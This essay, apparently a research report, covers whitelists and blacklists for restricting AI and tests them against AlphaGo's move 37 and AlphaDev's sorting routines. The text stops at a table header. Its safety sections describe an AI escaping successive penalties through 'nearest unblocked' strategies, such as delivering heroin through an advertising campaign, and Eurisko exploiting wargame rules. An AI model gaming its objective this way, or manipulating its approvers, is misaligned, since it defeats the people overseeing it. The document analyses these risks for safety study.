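# AI discoveries that a list of approved solutions would have excluded

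## Whitelists, and how to tell what one would have excluded

A whitelist is a list of what a system may do, with everything else excluded, whereas a blacklist lists what a system may not do and leaves the rest open. Parents setting up a tablet for a child, for example, can list forty websites that the child may open, or they can list the websites that the child may not. Suppose a good children's encyclopedia and a casino site go online the next day. The whitelist would block both, and the blacklist would allow both. Since the parents knew of neither site when they wrote the list, the type of list they chose determines whether they mistakenly block the encyclopedia or mistakenly allow the casino.

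Designers of artificial intelligence face the same choice when they limit what a program may do or propose. The case for a whitelist is safety. The known drawback is that a program confined to solutions people have already thought of cannot produce new ones, and programs have produced some, the best known being move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. The size of the loss depends on what the list contains and on how much of the loss the program could have made up by searching harder among the allowed options.

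### The argument for whitelists

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the website Arbital. He, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote there about the safety of advanced AI from about 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*.

Suppose a program ranks plans by some criterion and picks the top one, X. The programmers dislike X and add a penalty meant to cover it. The original criterion still applies, so whatever made X score well still raises the scores of similar plans. The new winner may well be the plan most like X that the penalty does not cover.

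Yudkowsky's illustration is an AI with the goal of human happiness. At first its best plans are harmless, such as telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage. Then the programmers add computing power, the AI can consider more plans, and giving people heroin ranks highest. They subtract 100 points from any plan in which the AI administers heroin, and cocaine ranks highest. They penalise every prohibited drug, and the next plan is to develop a drug that nobody has prohibited yet. They penalise forcibly giving people any psychoactive drug, and later plans deliver the heroin through a separate machine, then through paid humans, and finally through an advertising campaign that persuades people to take it voluntarily. In the page's notation, the AI's utility function U_i has a bad optimum X_i, and the programmers add a penalty P_i to get U_{i+1}. The penalty works until the options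 expand again, when U_{i+1} has an optimum X_{i+1} that differs from X_i by the minimum needed to escape P_i.

This happens only if three conditions hold. First, the program must be conducting a search in which a neighbour of the blocked option can serve the same goal. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, for example, one can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is a near-copy of it. Third, nobody can state exactly what counts as valuable in the domain. Chess does not meet this last condition. Good moves are hard to identify, but the rules define a won position exactly, so a chess programmer does not need an endless series of patches to say what good play is. The argument is therefore weakest where an exact rule scores the result, and several of the discoveries in later sections come from such domains.

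One documented case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat used to design fleets for a naval wargame. A reader's comment beneath Stuart Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* quotes his account. The rules required each player to keep part of the fleet's tonnage away from the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's design used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships in the front line could trade places with fresh ones in the rear. The rules explicitly permitted the exchange, though players had used it only in desperation. The tournament directors changed the rules for 1982, but by Lenat's account the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole involved a ship that, once damaged, sank itself so as not to slow the fleet. A whitelist of conventional fleet designs would have excluded the self-sinking ship, but also the warship tenders, which were a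 real discovery about the game. This is a single case, told by the program's own maker. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) calls the capacity to solve problems in surprising ways "a feature, not a bug", but notes that the same capacity finds exploits that meet the stated goal and miss the intended one.

Armstrong proposed, roughly, that a program could learn what the patches have in common. A cleaning robot ordered not to break white vases, then blue ones, then red ones, should infer that it ought not to break vases. He left open whether enough patches would let an AI infer restrictions of a quite different kind. Yudkowsky was pessimistic, because a short word can stand for a very complicated boundary. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of possible non-poisonous molecules has no simple description, and a few labelled examples will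 hardly be enough to identify it. He concluded that AIs should operate inside "conservative categories containing actively whitelisted strategies" rather than in an ever-growing space of all conceivable policies with some categories subtracted.

Christiano, replying in the comments to Arbital's page, accepted the mechanism but saw it as a reductio of building AI to maximise an explicitly written goal. A system that maximises X while an ad hoc penalty rules out some bad solutions looked to him "totally doomed", and he expected reasonable people to spend their time on other designs. Yudkowsky suggested that they really disagreed about whether advanced agents will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He thought they would. He supposed that Christiano thought they would not, because Christiano had in mind agents that choose the steps a human would approve of. Yudkowsky was ready to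 bet that those agents would also turn out to maximise something once anybody worked out the architecture.

If Christiano is right, whitelists and blacklists are both attempts to fix a kind of agent that nobody should build. But his alternative, in which a human approves the agent's steps, has the same drawback as a whitelist. If the human approves only the steps he recognises as good, the agent is limited to what he can recognise, even without a written list.

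### Conservative concepts, and asking first

A whitelist that named each permitted action individually would be of little use, because even a routine task differs in some detail each time. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* therefore treats the problem as drawing a boundary around approved examples. The boundary should be simple and include as little as possible.

Suppose someone has a category of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these answers, but it also includes −1 and numbers of any size. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and conservative. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and more conservative. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the most conservative, and it just repeats the examples.

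The same page applies this to an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. People show it five burritos and five other things. If it learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, the rule might allow poisoned burritos, because none of the five other things was one. If people add a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples, the rule may still allow ricin, and if they add ricin, it may still allow radioactive iodine. The heroin example has the same problem, with penalties instead of negative examples. A conservative learner instead stays close to the five approved burritos, which happen not to be poisonous, so nobody has to think of every poison. Its rule must still allow a sixth burrito that is not molecule-for-molecule identical to any of the five.

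Conservative planning applies the idea to the steps as well as the product. To make a burrito, a conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them, as people usually do, rather than build nanomachinery to assemble it. In the page's second example, human players in a computer game move along the ground, but an AI that has to move a box across the room can fly. The conservative plan keeps to the ground. That may lose nothing, but flying may have been the better way to move boxes.

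For such cases, Arbital proposes that the AI flag the unusual step as non-conservative and present it to the user before acting. If synthesising the burrito really had fewer side effects than any other plan, the AI could ask permission to do it, so the whitelist would apparently no longer exclude a good unlisted solution. The page cautions that flagging inherits the standard problems of having users check things, and that conservatism must itself have no loopholes if anyone relies on it to restrain a very powerful search.

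The most concrete of these proposals came with code. In *Worrying about the Vase* (June 2018), the researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, suggested listing permitted effects instead of permitted plans. His agent keeps a set of probabilities for what each object around it is. When an action shifts those probabilities, say from "vase" to "broken vase", a penalty proportional to the shift is subtracted from the agent's task reward, unless the change is on the whitelist. Designers can show the agent examples of acceptable changes instead of writing the list by hand.

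Turner tried this in 100 randomly generated grid worlds, small boards where an agent earns its reward by reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke over 80 vases on the way. The agent with the whitelist finished every board without side effects at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise. This shows that the mechanism works when the program already has its objects sorted into kinds and few kinds of change can occur, conditions much simpler than those in a real kitchen.

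An incomplete whitelist, Turner wrote, means "missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior". He acknowledged that whitelisting could leave people stuck in a future that is tolerable but worse than it need be. To address this, he suggested letting the agent propose additions to the list, while making it indifferent to the answer so that it has no reason to manipulate the person who decides. A commenter mentioned a related method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which the agent may ask a human about changing a small number of features outside the list, because whitelists can restrict an agent more than they need to.

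Rohin Shah, who started the weekly Alignment Newsletter, raised the most relevant objection. To let an agent paint any tile, a whitelist would have to include red to blue, blue to red, red to yellow and every other pair, and no set of demonstrations will contain them all. The agent must therefore generalise from the list. But an agent that controls traffic lights and has learned that it may turn a red light green should not infer that it may turn a green light red. Shah asked what rule would allow the first generalisation and prevent the second. TurnTrout largely conceded the point. He replied that in a version that measures how similar one change is to another, permission to paint one tile would lower the penalty for painting others without removing it, and he did not see how to expect more than that.

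The objection applies directly to discoveries, because whoever decides which unlisted things are close enough to the listed ones to count also decides whether a new solution is allowed. The kind of list matters too. The lists that would have excluded discoveries are lists of solutions, whereas Turner's agent could play a new move in a board game without penalty because the move breaks no vases.

### What a list leaves out

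Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the extreme case. An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts we do not and can use them to form strategies we would not recognise in advance as successful. The example is of people in the eleventh century who want to cool their house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. If they were shown a sketch of an air conditioner, with no demonstration or explanation, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they do not know the physics that makes it work.

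A whitelist of cooling methods from that century would omit the air conditioner. Flagging it wouldn't have helped either, because the owner who was shown the inventor's sketch would reasonably have turned it down. Christiano described the same difficulty from the approver's side in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*. In his example, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The approver can sign off and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse, but a policy of refusing means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

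In the air-conditioner example, people who cannot follow the design can still switch the machine on and read a thermometer. So the loss from a whitelist with flagging depends heavily on the evaluator, meaning the program, rule or experiment that scores a candidate solution. If a test is cheap and harmless, a person can approve a solution they don't understand because it scored well. But testing the accelerator is expensive, and testing some plans would cause the harm people hoped to avoid.

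A program can also be less competent than people overall and still surprise them. Arbital points out that this can happen because the program looks in a part of the search space (everything the search could in principle output) that people handle badly, and that most anecdotes of surprising algorithms can be read this way. A fairly simple program can therefore find a solution that is missing from an expert's list, and the expert may fully understand it a minute later.

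A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* says that conservative generalisation leaves an agent at "a significant disadvantage" to one without the restriction, but gives no figure.

### A test for discoveries already made

The following sections contain estimates of this figure, or bounds on it, from discoveries that AI systems have already made. The test, which is this report's own, is to reconstruct the whitelist that experts could have written at the time and then estimate how much of the improvement lay outside it.

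One list will not do for the first part, since a whitelist can be drawn at very different widths.

- A whitelist of building blocks is the widest kind. It names permitted elements, such as legal moves, machine instructions or optical parts, and allows any combination of them.
- A whitelist of methods names the kinds of solution that experts had described before the discovery.
- A whitelist of known solutions is the narrowest. It names particular solutions already in use or in print.

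A whitelist can cover elements, methods or complete solutions. For a burrito, these would be the approved ingredients, the ways of cooking and filling that cooks have described, and the recipes in the cookbooks. The list of elements is the widest and seldom excludes a discovery, because designers usually build the search space from those elements. For the same reason, it gives little protection where harmless elements can combine into something harmful. A list that permitted any combination of the chemical elements in an ordinary burrito would permit botulinum toxin. The list of complete solutions is the narrowest and excludes every discovery by definition, since what is already in print is not new. Most of the argument will therefore be about the whitelist of methods, which is unfortunately the hardest of the three to reconstruct.

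The reconstruction may draw only on documents older than the discovery: textbooks, surveys, papers, manuals and records of play. Experts' later accounts of their own surprise may suggest where to look in those documents, but cannot replace them. This rule probably makes the reconstructed list somewhat narrower than a real one would have been, because experts writing a whitelist might have included ideas they had never published.

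For the second part, call the best solution known before the AI's result the previous best. The gain outside the list is the value of the solution found minus the value of the best solution that the same search would have found within the whitelist. Dividing by the whole improvement gives the share lost:

share lost = (value found − best value the same search reaches within the list) / (value found − previous best)

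In an invented example, the previous best solution scores 100 and an AI system finds one that scores 110. With the same computing time, but confined to the whitelist of methods, the same system reaches 107. The whitelist therefore loses 3 of the 10 points of improvement, or 30%.

Only the restricted search shows how much of the gain came from unfamiliar ideas and how much from more work. The previous best is what people reached with the time, patience and computers they had. A machine that tries millions of candidates will often beat it with familiar methods, which a whitelist would have allowed. Comparing the discovery with the previous best alone would therefore count all 10 points as gains the whitelist would have excluded, when 7 of them were possible under it.

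Hardly anyone runs the restricted search, because researchers who have a better solution have little reason to repeat the work using only the list. The best substitute is a later result by ordinary methods. If somebody scores 108 with a technique from an old textbook a year after the invented discovery, the list must already have contained a solution worth at least 108. If the restricted search had found it, the share lost would have been 2 points out of 10, or 20%. The later result is only evidence of what that search would have found, because the AI system might have missed the solution. The later researcher also knew that 110 was possible and may have borrowed part of the new idea without acknowledging it, so the method has to pass the same date check as everything else on the list. If nobody closes the gap, that is also evidence, though weak unless capable people have tried.

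When lower scores are better, as with the number of steps in a procedure, both differences in the formula change sign, so the share stays the same. The share can be negative. A restricted search has fewer solutions to consider and might have reached 112, in which case the whitelist would have helped. For a single theorem, the share is either 0 or 100%, because a search either finds a proof or doesn't.

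The share of an improvement that lay outside the list depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a program took 100 seconds, the discovery cuts this to 50, and a search restricted to the list would have cut it to 75. Measured in seconds, half of the improvement lay outside the list. Measured in runs per hour, the three figures are 36, 72 and 48, so the share outside is 24 out of 36, or two thirds. Both scales are valid, but the natural choice is the one the evaluator used to score candidates during the search, and using any other scale needs a reason.

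A worse danger is that once a solution is known, anyone can describe a category wide enough to include it. River water running over a surface cools a house by carrying heat away in a moving fluid, and so does an air conditioner, so an eleventh-century list that included "carry heat away in a moving fluid" would have covered the air conditioner. But nobody at the time had drawn that category, and having it would not have brought an owner any closer to approving the sketch. Similarly, 9 belongs with 3, 5, 13 and 19 if the category is "odd" but not if it is "prime", and a person who has just been handed a 9 will find "odd" the more natural word. It is just as easy to make any solution seem unprecedented by describing it narrowly enough. A category therefore counts as part of a whitelist of methods only if a document from before the discovery names it, and names it narrowly enough that a reader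 could have used it to rule something out.

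## AlphaGo's move 37

In the board game Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a stone or connected group is removed if the opponent fills every empty point around it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. These rules hardly help anyone judge who is ahead in an unfinished game. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can work through all the continuations.

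Players measure a stone's height in lines from the nearest edge. Stones on the third line are good for claiming territory along the side, and stones on the fourth line give up some of that territory for influence over the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The target is usually on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth. The defender pushes along underneath and takes territory, while the attacker builds a wall facing the centre. If the target is on the fourth line, the shoulder hit has to go on the fifth, and the defender gets an extra row of territory. Most players thought the wall was not worth that much territory.

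On 10 March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo played the second of its five games against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo was a program by DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. Lee, playing White, had just played at Q11, on the fourth line from the right-hand edge. AlphaGo answered at P10, diagonally below it and on the fifth line. This was move 37, counting both players' stones.

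Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, was giving the English commentary. He put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it somewhere else, apparently thinking someone had relayed the move wrongly. He later called the move "creative" and "unique". Another professional, An Younggil, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit". Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying.

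### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before the Seoul match. The Seoul version had better networks and a better search, but DeepMind presented it as the same design.

The first component is a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict human players' next moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked 6 to 9 dan there. On positions held back from training, its first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier result by another group.

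The second component, a value network, estimates who will win from a given position. Training it on the human games failed because it memorised how those games had ended. The team instead had the program play over 30 million games against itself and used one position from each. The human-trained policy network began each game, the program then picked one move at random from all the legal ones, and a stronger policy network, improved by self-play, finished the game. The training set used the position just after the random move. The value network therefore learned what tends to happen after moves that no sensible player would consider, some of which must have been better than they looked.

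A third component, the rollout policy, predicts human moves much more crudely than the policy network, matching them only 24% of the time, but it takes two millionths of a second rather than three thousandths. AlphaGo uses it to play a position out quickly to the end and see who wins.

Tree search combines the three. AlphaGo runs many simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet explored. It scores that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. The score then goes back up the line and updates the running average for every move along it. At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the largest value of

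Q + u, where u = c × P × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average score of the simulations that have gone through the move, and P is the prior, the probability the policy network gave the move before any search. The constant c was 5 in the match against Fan Hui. The term u is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves a human would probably play, shrinks as the search visits a move, and slowly grows while the search visits other moves. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

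A simplified example shows how the search can come to try a move with a tiny prior. Suppose the favourite has a prior of 0.5 and an average score of 0.1, which means a 55% chance of winning. An odd move has a prior of 0.0001, and its score counts as 0 until the search tries it. After 100 simulations, nearly all on the favourite, the odd move has a total of 5 × 0.0001 × 10 = 0.005, and the favourite has about 0.35. After 10,000 simulations, the totals are 0.05 and 0.125. The search first tries the odd move when the totals meet, at about 50,000 simulations.

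If the odd move scores 0.2, a 60% chance of winning, it is now ahead, and the search will keep choosing it as long as the score holds. It needs roughly another 50,000 simulations to overtake the favourite in visits. DeepMind put AlphaGo's speed at 60,000 positions a second, so this takes seconds. As a safeguard, the program also searched for longer whenever the most visited move was not the highest-scoring one. If the odd move scores 0.05 instead, the search returns to it only occasionally.

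Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, argued that the move must have had a very high score to overcome its low prior, and that the score must have come from the value network, because the rollout policy had learned from human play. The first claim is a little too strong. The effect of a low prior fades as simulations accumulate, so the move only had to score better than its rivals. The second claim is plausible but doesn't follow, since a rollout starts after the unusual move has been played, and human-like play from there could also have favoured Black. Bailey also noted that the search isn't guaranteed to try every legal move, which is true of any search that has to stop.

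A whitelist would have given any unlisted move a prior of exactly 0. The move's bonus would then have stayed at 0 however long the search ran, and the search would never have chosen it over a favourite with a positive score. Some earlier programs came close to this. According to Silver and colleagues, the strongest Go programs of the time used predictions of expert moves to narrow the search to a beam of likely ones. AlphaGo instead used its predictions to decide which moves to search first.

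### One chance in ten thousand

In its post at the end of the match, Google wrote that, "based on our data", there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. This is an early statement of the famous figure, though perhaps not the first. Google Arts & Culture attributes the figure to AlphaGo's own calculations, so it probably came from the policy network, the part of AlphaGo that best predicted human moves.

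If so, the figure is a prediction about the kind of player in the training data. Those players were strong, but they played on an online server, and 35% of their games were handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones. The figure didn't come from a survey of professionals or a count of how often humans had played the move in this position, which had almost certainly never occurred before. The 57% accuracy measures how often the network's first choice matched the human move, not whether moves it rates at 1 in 10,000 are played that often.

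With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have played P10 about 30 times as often as the network predicted a human would.

But surprising moves can be common even when the odds against each one are long. Suppose 100 of the empty points each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being chosen. A human would then play on one of them about once in every 100 moves, or about once per player in a long game. The odds against move 37 therefore show that it was unexpected, but not how often players surprise the network.

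They also depend on whose games a network learned from. KataGo, a later and stronger open-source program, learned from games against itself. According to its main developer, a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search.

### Which list would have excluded it

A whitelist of building blocks, here the legal moves, would have allowed move 37. If the whitelist had instead contained only known solutions, it would have excluded move 37 and nearly every other available move, because by that point a game has usually diverged from all recorded games. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, makes a related distinction in *From games to biology and beyond*, writing that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, not only a new strategy within it.

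It is harder to tell whether a whitelist of methods would have excluded the move. The shoulder hit was a standard technique, and An used its standard name without hesitation. A list that included "shoulder hits" would have allowed the move, but one that included only "shoulder hits against stones on the third line" would have excluded it. The answer depends on whether experts would have written that restriction down.

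Later accounts suggest that a list of approved moves would have excluded move 37. Google Arts & Culture quotes a speaker who says the move "goes against all conventional teaching", and *The move that taught a machine to dream*, by letranconghung, presents the ban on fifth-line shoulder hits as a 2,500-year-old rule. Both accounts date from after the game, and the second wrongly puts the stone at K10, the centre of the board. AlphaGo's policy network is better evidence because it was trained on 160,000 earlier games. If its estimate is roughly right, strong players hardly ever chose such a move in such a position. A list based on what strong players did would therefore probably have left move 37 out, although a list of Go's named moves, such as the shoulder hit, would have included it.

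### What the next-best move was worth

AlphaGo's win is very weak evidence of how good move 37 was, because the other 210 moves also affected the result. An thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame, though Lee felt he had never been ahead. An also called Lee's reply to the shoulder hit "exquisite".

Hassabis calls the move decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. But a move can prove useful without being better than the alternatives. A different move would have led to a different game, in which another stone might have been in the right place.

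AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a stronger program, would have made another exchange first and then played the same move. This confirms that the shoulder hit was good, though it was not KataGo's first choice at that moment. A list that banned the shoulder hit would have ruled out KataGo's sequence too.

According to KataGo's developer, the program's estimate of who is winning hardly changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, and both players had other options that were about equally good. The possible continuations were not hard to see, but professionals did not realise that the resulting shapes would serve Black well over the next 50 or 100 moves.

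If that is right, going outside the list gained almost nothing. The share lost is then nearly meaningless, because it divides one very small difference by another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that move 37 gave Black a 52% chance of winning, the best conventional move 51.8%, and the move a professional would have chosen 51%. The share lost would be 0.2 out of 1, or 20%, but the total gain would be only one percentage point, and an engine's estimates may easily be off by more than 0.2 points. The developer's assessment supports only the conclusion that the stakes were small.

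A whitelist would apply to every move, though, and small losses can add up over a game. The proper test would be a long match between two copies of AlphaGo, one of them restricted to moves whose prior probability exceeds some threshold. Silver and colleagues did not include such a copy in their internal tournament between variants of the program, but one of their comparisons is suggestive. The full single-machine program was rated 2,890, while a version that took its priors from a simpler model based on local patterns, instead of from the policy network, was rated 2,077. A gap of 813 points on that scale means the stronger version should win about 99% of games.

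Good predictions of human moves were very useful to a program with only a few seconds to think. Silver and colleagues also found that the policy network trained on human games guided the search better than the one improved by self-play, although the self-play network was the stronger player by itself. They supposed that humans choose a diverse set of promising moves, while self-play had concentrated on a single best one. A sensible whitelist might therefore have done AlphaGo little harm, or even helped it by saving time.

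DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. Hassabis describes it as arguably the strongest player in history. It shows that a program could reach that level without human examples, but its design also differed in other ways, so its strength cannot be credited to their absence alone.

### Lee's move 78

Three days later, in game 4, Lee was in trouble and placed a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. Google put the odds of this move, number 78, at 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. AlphaGo played badly after that, and Lee won his only game of the match.

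According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), David Silver, the lead researcher, cancelled the next day's activities so the team could look for a bug, but they found none. "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," his colleague Ioannis Antonoglou told the publication.

The selection rule may explain what went wrong, because AlphaGo used the same kind of prior to predict its opponent's moves as to choose its own. The search explores a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 very little until it has visited the preceding position many thousands of times, and it visits positions several moves ahead far less often than the current one. AlphaGo therefore probably hadn't searched the wedge in any depth before its opponent played it. Narrowing a search to familiar moves can make it miss threats as well as opportunities.

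Yet move 78 was apparently not sound. Go players who analysed it found that Black could have refuted it by threatening to capture the stone from below. In 2018 one amateur tested the position with Leela Zero, an open-source program. Its search did not try move 78 in about five million simulations. When he played the move himself and had the program continue for both sides, Black still won. But Leela Zero also missed the refutation, so this result is only limited evidence about the position.

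Humans were equally unlikely to play either move, but the moves differed in merit. Move 37 was good by the standards of later engines, though it probably changed little. Move 78 was probably refutable, but it won the game because AlphaGo failed to refute it. A list based on how likely humans are to play a move would have excluded both.

### Yudkowsky's reading, before and after game 4

Yudkowsky, whose case for whitelists opened the discussion, wrote *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) after AlphaGo's second win. He presents the match as a small illustration of strong cognitive uncontainability, the condition of the eleventh-century householder faced with an air conditioner. Professionals had failed to predict AlphaGo's moves and could not recognise them as powerful even after seeing them.

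He also pointed out that AlphaGo maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would play for a nearly certain win by a point and a half rather than a likely win by 20. Human players associate winning with a visible lead in territory. AlphaGo could do without one, and boards that looked even to professionals might already have been lost for Lee. A whitelist of moves that visibly gain territory would have excluded this style of play.

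Yudkowsky concluded that if a person thinks X is the best move and AlphaGo plays Y, the person should assume they overestimated X or underestimated Y. He compared spotting AlphaGo's mistakes to seeing exploitable patterns in share prices with the naked eye.

Then AlphaGo lost game 4. Yudkowsky added a note that the result had "at least partially invalidated" the essay, and that it might take several years to learn what truly superhuman play looked like. He now guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", meaning that many of its moves looked stupid because people could not understand them, and a few really were stupid. He maintained that the argument for deference held for chess programs, which had been far better than human players for years.

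The later engine analysis supports the revision. It also makes move 37 a weaker example of uncontainability than the essay suggests, because professionals could follow the continuations and misjudged only their long-term value.

Both games are relevant to the proposal that an AI should ask a human before doing anything unlisted. Redmond's first reaction suggests that a professional asked to approve move 37 on the spot might well have refused, though refusing would have done little harm. A professional following Yudkowsky's rule would have approved it, along with the blunders of game 4. To tell the good move from the blunders, the approver would have needed an independent evaluator, such as a second strong program, and none existed in March 2016.

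### What human players learned

The effect on human play is easier to measure than the value of one move. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare each move with the one the program would have made, which required 58 billion simulated game patterns. They also recorded whether each move was novel, meaning that nobody had played it before in the same sequence.

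Professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves became more frequent and more associated with higher quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs may have prompted players to leave traditional strategies and explore. The timing fits this explanation but does not prove it, because players could also use the programs at any time to find their ordinary mistakes. KataGo's developer thinks this feedback probably mattered more than any large change in strategy.

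For whitelists, the important change is in the quality of novel moves. A list of moves already on record would have become a greater handicap after 2016, because the moves outside it had become better. A whitelist can become more of a handicap in this way even if nobody changes it.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to transfer unfamiliar ideas deliberately. They worked with AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero and the basis of AlphaDev. AlphaZero had taught itself chess from the rules. The researchers searched the patterns of activity inside its network for concepts, and kept those that another network could learn from example positions and that seemed to go beyond what human games contained.

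Four top grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and solved further positions. All four improved. Because the experiment had so few participants and compared each only with his or her own earlier score, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. The results do suggest that experts can learn to recognise some ideas that their own list would have lacked, once a program has been free to find them.

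## AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind also applied AlphaZero's method to computer code, which is easier to judge than a move in Go because anyone can run and time it. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, presented AlphaDev, which writes very short routines for sorting numbers. Two of its tricks, the swap move and the copy move, each save one instruction. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, Mankowitz and Michi (2023) compared these tricks with AlphaGo's move 37 because the code seems to skip a necessary step.

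A program that sorts a long list usually splits it into smaller and smaller pieces. When a piece has only a few items, the program calls a short routine written for that number of items. Sorting a million numbers can take hundreds of thousands of these calls, so software libraries keep fixed routines for three, four and five items. AlphaDev's routines went into libc++, the C++ library of the open-source LLVM project.

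Programmers write in a language such as C++, and a compiler translates this into assembly instructions, each of which makes the processor do one small step. The processor works on values in registers, a handful of very fast storage slots. Fixed sorting routines need only three kinds of instruction:

- A move copies a value from one place to another.
- A compare records which of two values is larger.
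- A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison came out a certain way.

Most programs also use jumps, which send the processor to a different part of the code. A jump that depends on the data is called a branch. Processors predict which way a branch will go so they can start on the next instructions early. With unsorted numbers, the prediction is often wrong and the processor has to discard that work, whereas conditional moves don't need a prediction.

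The best human-written routines for sorting a few items were sorting networks, which run the same sequence of compare-and-swap steps whatever the numbers are. On Intel and AMD processors, each step takes four instructions: a move to save a value, a compare and two conditional moves. A network for three items has three steps, or 12 instructions. Loading the three numbers from memory and storing them takes another six, for a total of 18.

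### Sorting as a game

AlphaDev starts with an empty program and adds one instruction per turn. Its input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program runs on a set of test inputs. A tree search guided by neural networks, as in AlphaGo, picks each instruction. The game ends after a limited number of turns.

Part of the reward is for correct output. Three items have only 13 possible orderings, counting ties, so the evaluator can test them all, and a program that passes is certainly correct. For the rest of the reward, AlphaDev either loses points for each instruction or earns them for a short running time. A network learned to predict running time, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. Training took two days at most.

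The search began with no example of a sorting program, but Mankowitz and colleagues limited it to a whitelisted subset of the processor's instructions. They also added rules, such as a ban on two compare instructions in a row, to exclude illegal or redundant choices.

### The swap move

The programmer Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, set out the 18-instruction routine and marked the line that AlphaDev had removed. Call the three input values a, b and c. The first compare-and-swap step puts b and c in order. Call the smaller of them B and the larger C, so that B is never greater than C. Value a is in a register called Low, C is in High, and a register called Middle is free. The next eight instructions are:

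1. Copy a into Middle.
2. Compare C with a.
3. If C is smaller, copy C into Middle, which now holds the smaller of a and C.
4. If C is smaller, copy a into High, which now holds the largest of the three values.
5. Copy Middle into Low.
6. Compare Middle with B.
7. If Middle is at least B, copy B into Low.
8. If Middle is less than B, copy B into Middle.

AlphaDev's version leaves out line 5, which copies Middle into Low, so Low still contains A when the processor reaches line 7. If Middle is at least B, line 7 overwrites Low anyway. If Middle is less than B, Low keeps its old value, which needs to equal Middle. Middle is the smaller of A and C, and C is never less than B, so Middle can be less than B only if it is A. Low already holds A, so the copy is unnecessary.

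With inputs 3, 1 and 2, for example, B is 1 and C is 2. Middle becomes 2 and High becomes 3. Low is still 3 until line 7 replaces it with 1. If the first input is 0 instead of 3, Middle becomes 0, Low stays 0, and line 8 changes Middle to 1.

Mankowitz and colleagues express this saving as a formula. The original code computes the smallest value as min(A, B, C), whereas AlphaDev's code computes min(A, B), which is enough when B ≤ C. The shorter formula seems to omit a comparison, but the program still makes all three.

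The copy move works similarly in a network for eight items. Three of the network's compare-and-swap steps act on four values, and one output is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier steps guarantee that D is at least min(A, C), so D cannot affect the result. AlphaDev computes max(B, min(A, C)) and saves one instruction. DeepMind's change to the library covered only three to five items, so it did not include the copy move.

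### Instruction counts and latencies

AlphaDev also wrote variable routines, which accept any number of items up to a maximum. The human benchmark for these checks how many items there are and calls the sorting network for that number. AlphaDev's routine for up to four items instead uses mostly the same code for three items as for four. It sorts a list of two separately, but for longer lists it sorts the first three items, then uses a simplified routine to put any fourth item in its place among them.

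Mankowitz and colleagues report these results:

| Routine | Instructions: human | Instructions: AlphaDev | Latency: human | Latency: AlphaDev | Latency saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
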